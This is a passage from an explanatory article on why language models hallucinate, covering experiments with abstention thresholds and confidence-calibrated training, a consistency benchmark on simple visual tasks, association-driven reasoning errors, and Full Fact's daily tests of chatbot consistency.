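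The models therefore responded to the suggestion of abstaining but hardly to the size of the penalty. The threshold still made little difference when Moon gave them the probability that a proposed answer was correct, so that they only had to compare two numbers. The results may not apply to the strongest models. None of the four finished models abstained noticeably more at 0.9 than at 0.75 on a version of SimpleQA, whereas Kalai and colleagues' four models abstained more as the threshold rose. Still, a high abstention rate alone does not show that a model is weighing its confidence against the penalty for an error.

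Applying the threshold outside the model gives more control. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct, converted its response into a probability using questions with known answers, and withheld the answer if that probability was below the threshold. The models then answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. At 0.5, this method clearly scored better than the "I abstain" instruction. But when Moon set up the conversion on one collection of trivia questions and used it on another with more obscure subjects, the models were overconfident, and at 0.75 they scored worse than if they had declined every question. A developer would need labelled examples similar to users' questions.

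Training a model to follow the threshold has had mixed results. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, then tested it at 0.3, where it should have answered more often than at 0.5. Instead, it answered 17% of questions at 0.3 and 31% at 0.5. A version trained on four thresholds did answer less often as the threshold rose, answering 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. However, asking it to reply in a few words made it answer 93% of questions at 0.75.

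*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that an earlier attempt by other researchers also failed to teach models to behave differently at different thresholds. It argues that training with one fixed penalty cannot serve users who want different levels of caution, and presents a new method that trains the model itself to adjust.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead trains the model to state its confidence along with each answer, and lets a rule outside the model decide whether to answer. In one version, a model that states confidence *p* earns 1 − (1 − *p*)² if its answer is right and loses *p*² if it is wrong. At 90% confidence, it earns 0.99 or loses 0.81. Its expected reward is highest when its stated confidence equals its true chance of being right. The same model can then serve both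 cautious and adventurous users, if its stated confidence remains accurate on new kinds of question.

Even a model that follows the rule perfectly in tests may guess in ordinary use, because users rarely state a penalty. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The rule also depends on the model being less confident when it is wrong, which may not be true for some errors.

### Errors that the proofs do not require

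Models still make mistakes on questions that are neither arbitrary nor hard to compute. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test Google DeepMind released in November, measured how consistently 18 models handle elementary tasks. Its 544 prompts come in groups of four closely related versions. One task is to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those in front that have no steam rising from them. Another is to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

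The top five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt. When four attempts at related prompts all had to succeed, their scores fell to between 80.5% and 92.4%, averaging 85.8%. For the weakest of the 18 models, the rate of succeeding at least once in four attempts was about 80 percentage points higher than the rate of succeeding every time.

For the top models, most of the drop comes from requiring four successes in a row. If errors occurred at random, a model that is right 96% of the time would succeed four times in a row 85% of the time (0.96^4), and one that is right 98% of the time would do so 92% of the time. The lower scores therefore suggest that the errors are scattered across many tasks, and they are not evidence of an additional weakness. If a model always failed the same few families and always passed the rest, its score would hardly have fallen. All five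 also succeeded at least once in every family, so they could do every kind of task in the test.

This test only partly measures hallucination. Visual tasks accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with these than with text. A model that miscounts the mugs in a picture makes a false statement, but it has misread the picture rather than invented a fact. If the same proportion held for the top five models, their non-visual errors would affect only about 0.5% to 1% of attempts. Kelly and colleagues also chose tasks that models were likely to fail, keeping a starting prompt only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts and the failure would seem absurd to people. Error rates on ordinary easy tasks should therefore be lower.

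None of the proofs shows that these errors must happen. The picture contains the answer, and a computer can count mugs. The errors could fall under Kalai and colleagues' category of badly suited models, but that category sets no minimum rate for a better model.

Models can also get a question wrong even when they can recall the relevant facts. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, gave models descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, followed by a fact that ruled one out. For example, a description might fit both Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi but add that the person did not formulate special relativity. Across 2,925 questions, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37%, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. The models often chose the wrong scientist even though they answered correctly when asked about the deciding fact alone.

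Hu and colleagues found similar errors in models' answers to 500 questions about everyday choices. In their opening example, someone wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there. On the 500 questions, Gemini was wrong 3.6% of the time, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%.

They explain such errors by the frequency of associations in the training text, such as the one between short distances and walking. Their theorem shows that a common association can determine the model's answer, but it assumes that the prompt does not change which of the two options the model ranks as more plausible. A model that uses the prompt properly would violate this assumption, so the theorem describes how a model can fail and does not set a minimum hallucination rate. These errors may also be harder to reduce through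 abstention than errors about forgotten birthdays, since a model that follows a strong association could be confident in its wrong answer.

Chatbots in everyday use also give inconsistent answers. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, is building a public test that puts the same questions to leading models every day. *A benchmark for AI to build trust* lists consistency among the test's five criteria, meaning that a chatbot should give materially the same answer over time and when people word the question differently. In an earlier trial in which chatbots assessed false claims, the charity found dozens of major errors.

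Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026) reports the project's first results, drawn from ten weeks of daily questions. Fact-checkers reviewed the repeated answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But in a handful of cases the answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model abandoned a coherent answer.

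Other errors were more stable: some chatbots presented old policies or figures as current, or gave the rules for one part of the UK as if they applied across the UK. Kalai and colleagues' double-check might catch an answer that is wrong on Sunday and right on Monday, because two attempts could disagree, but it would not catch an outdated rule that the chatbot gives every time.
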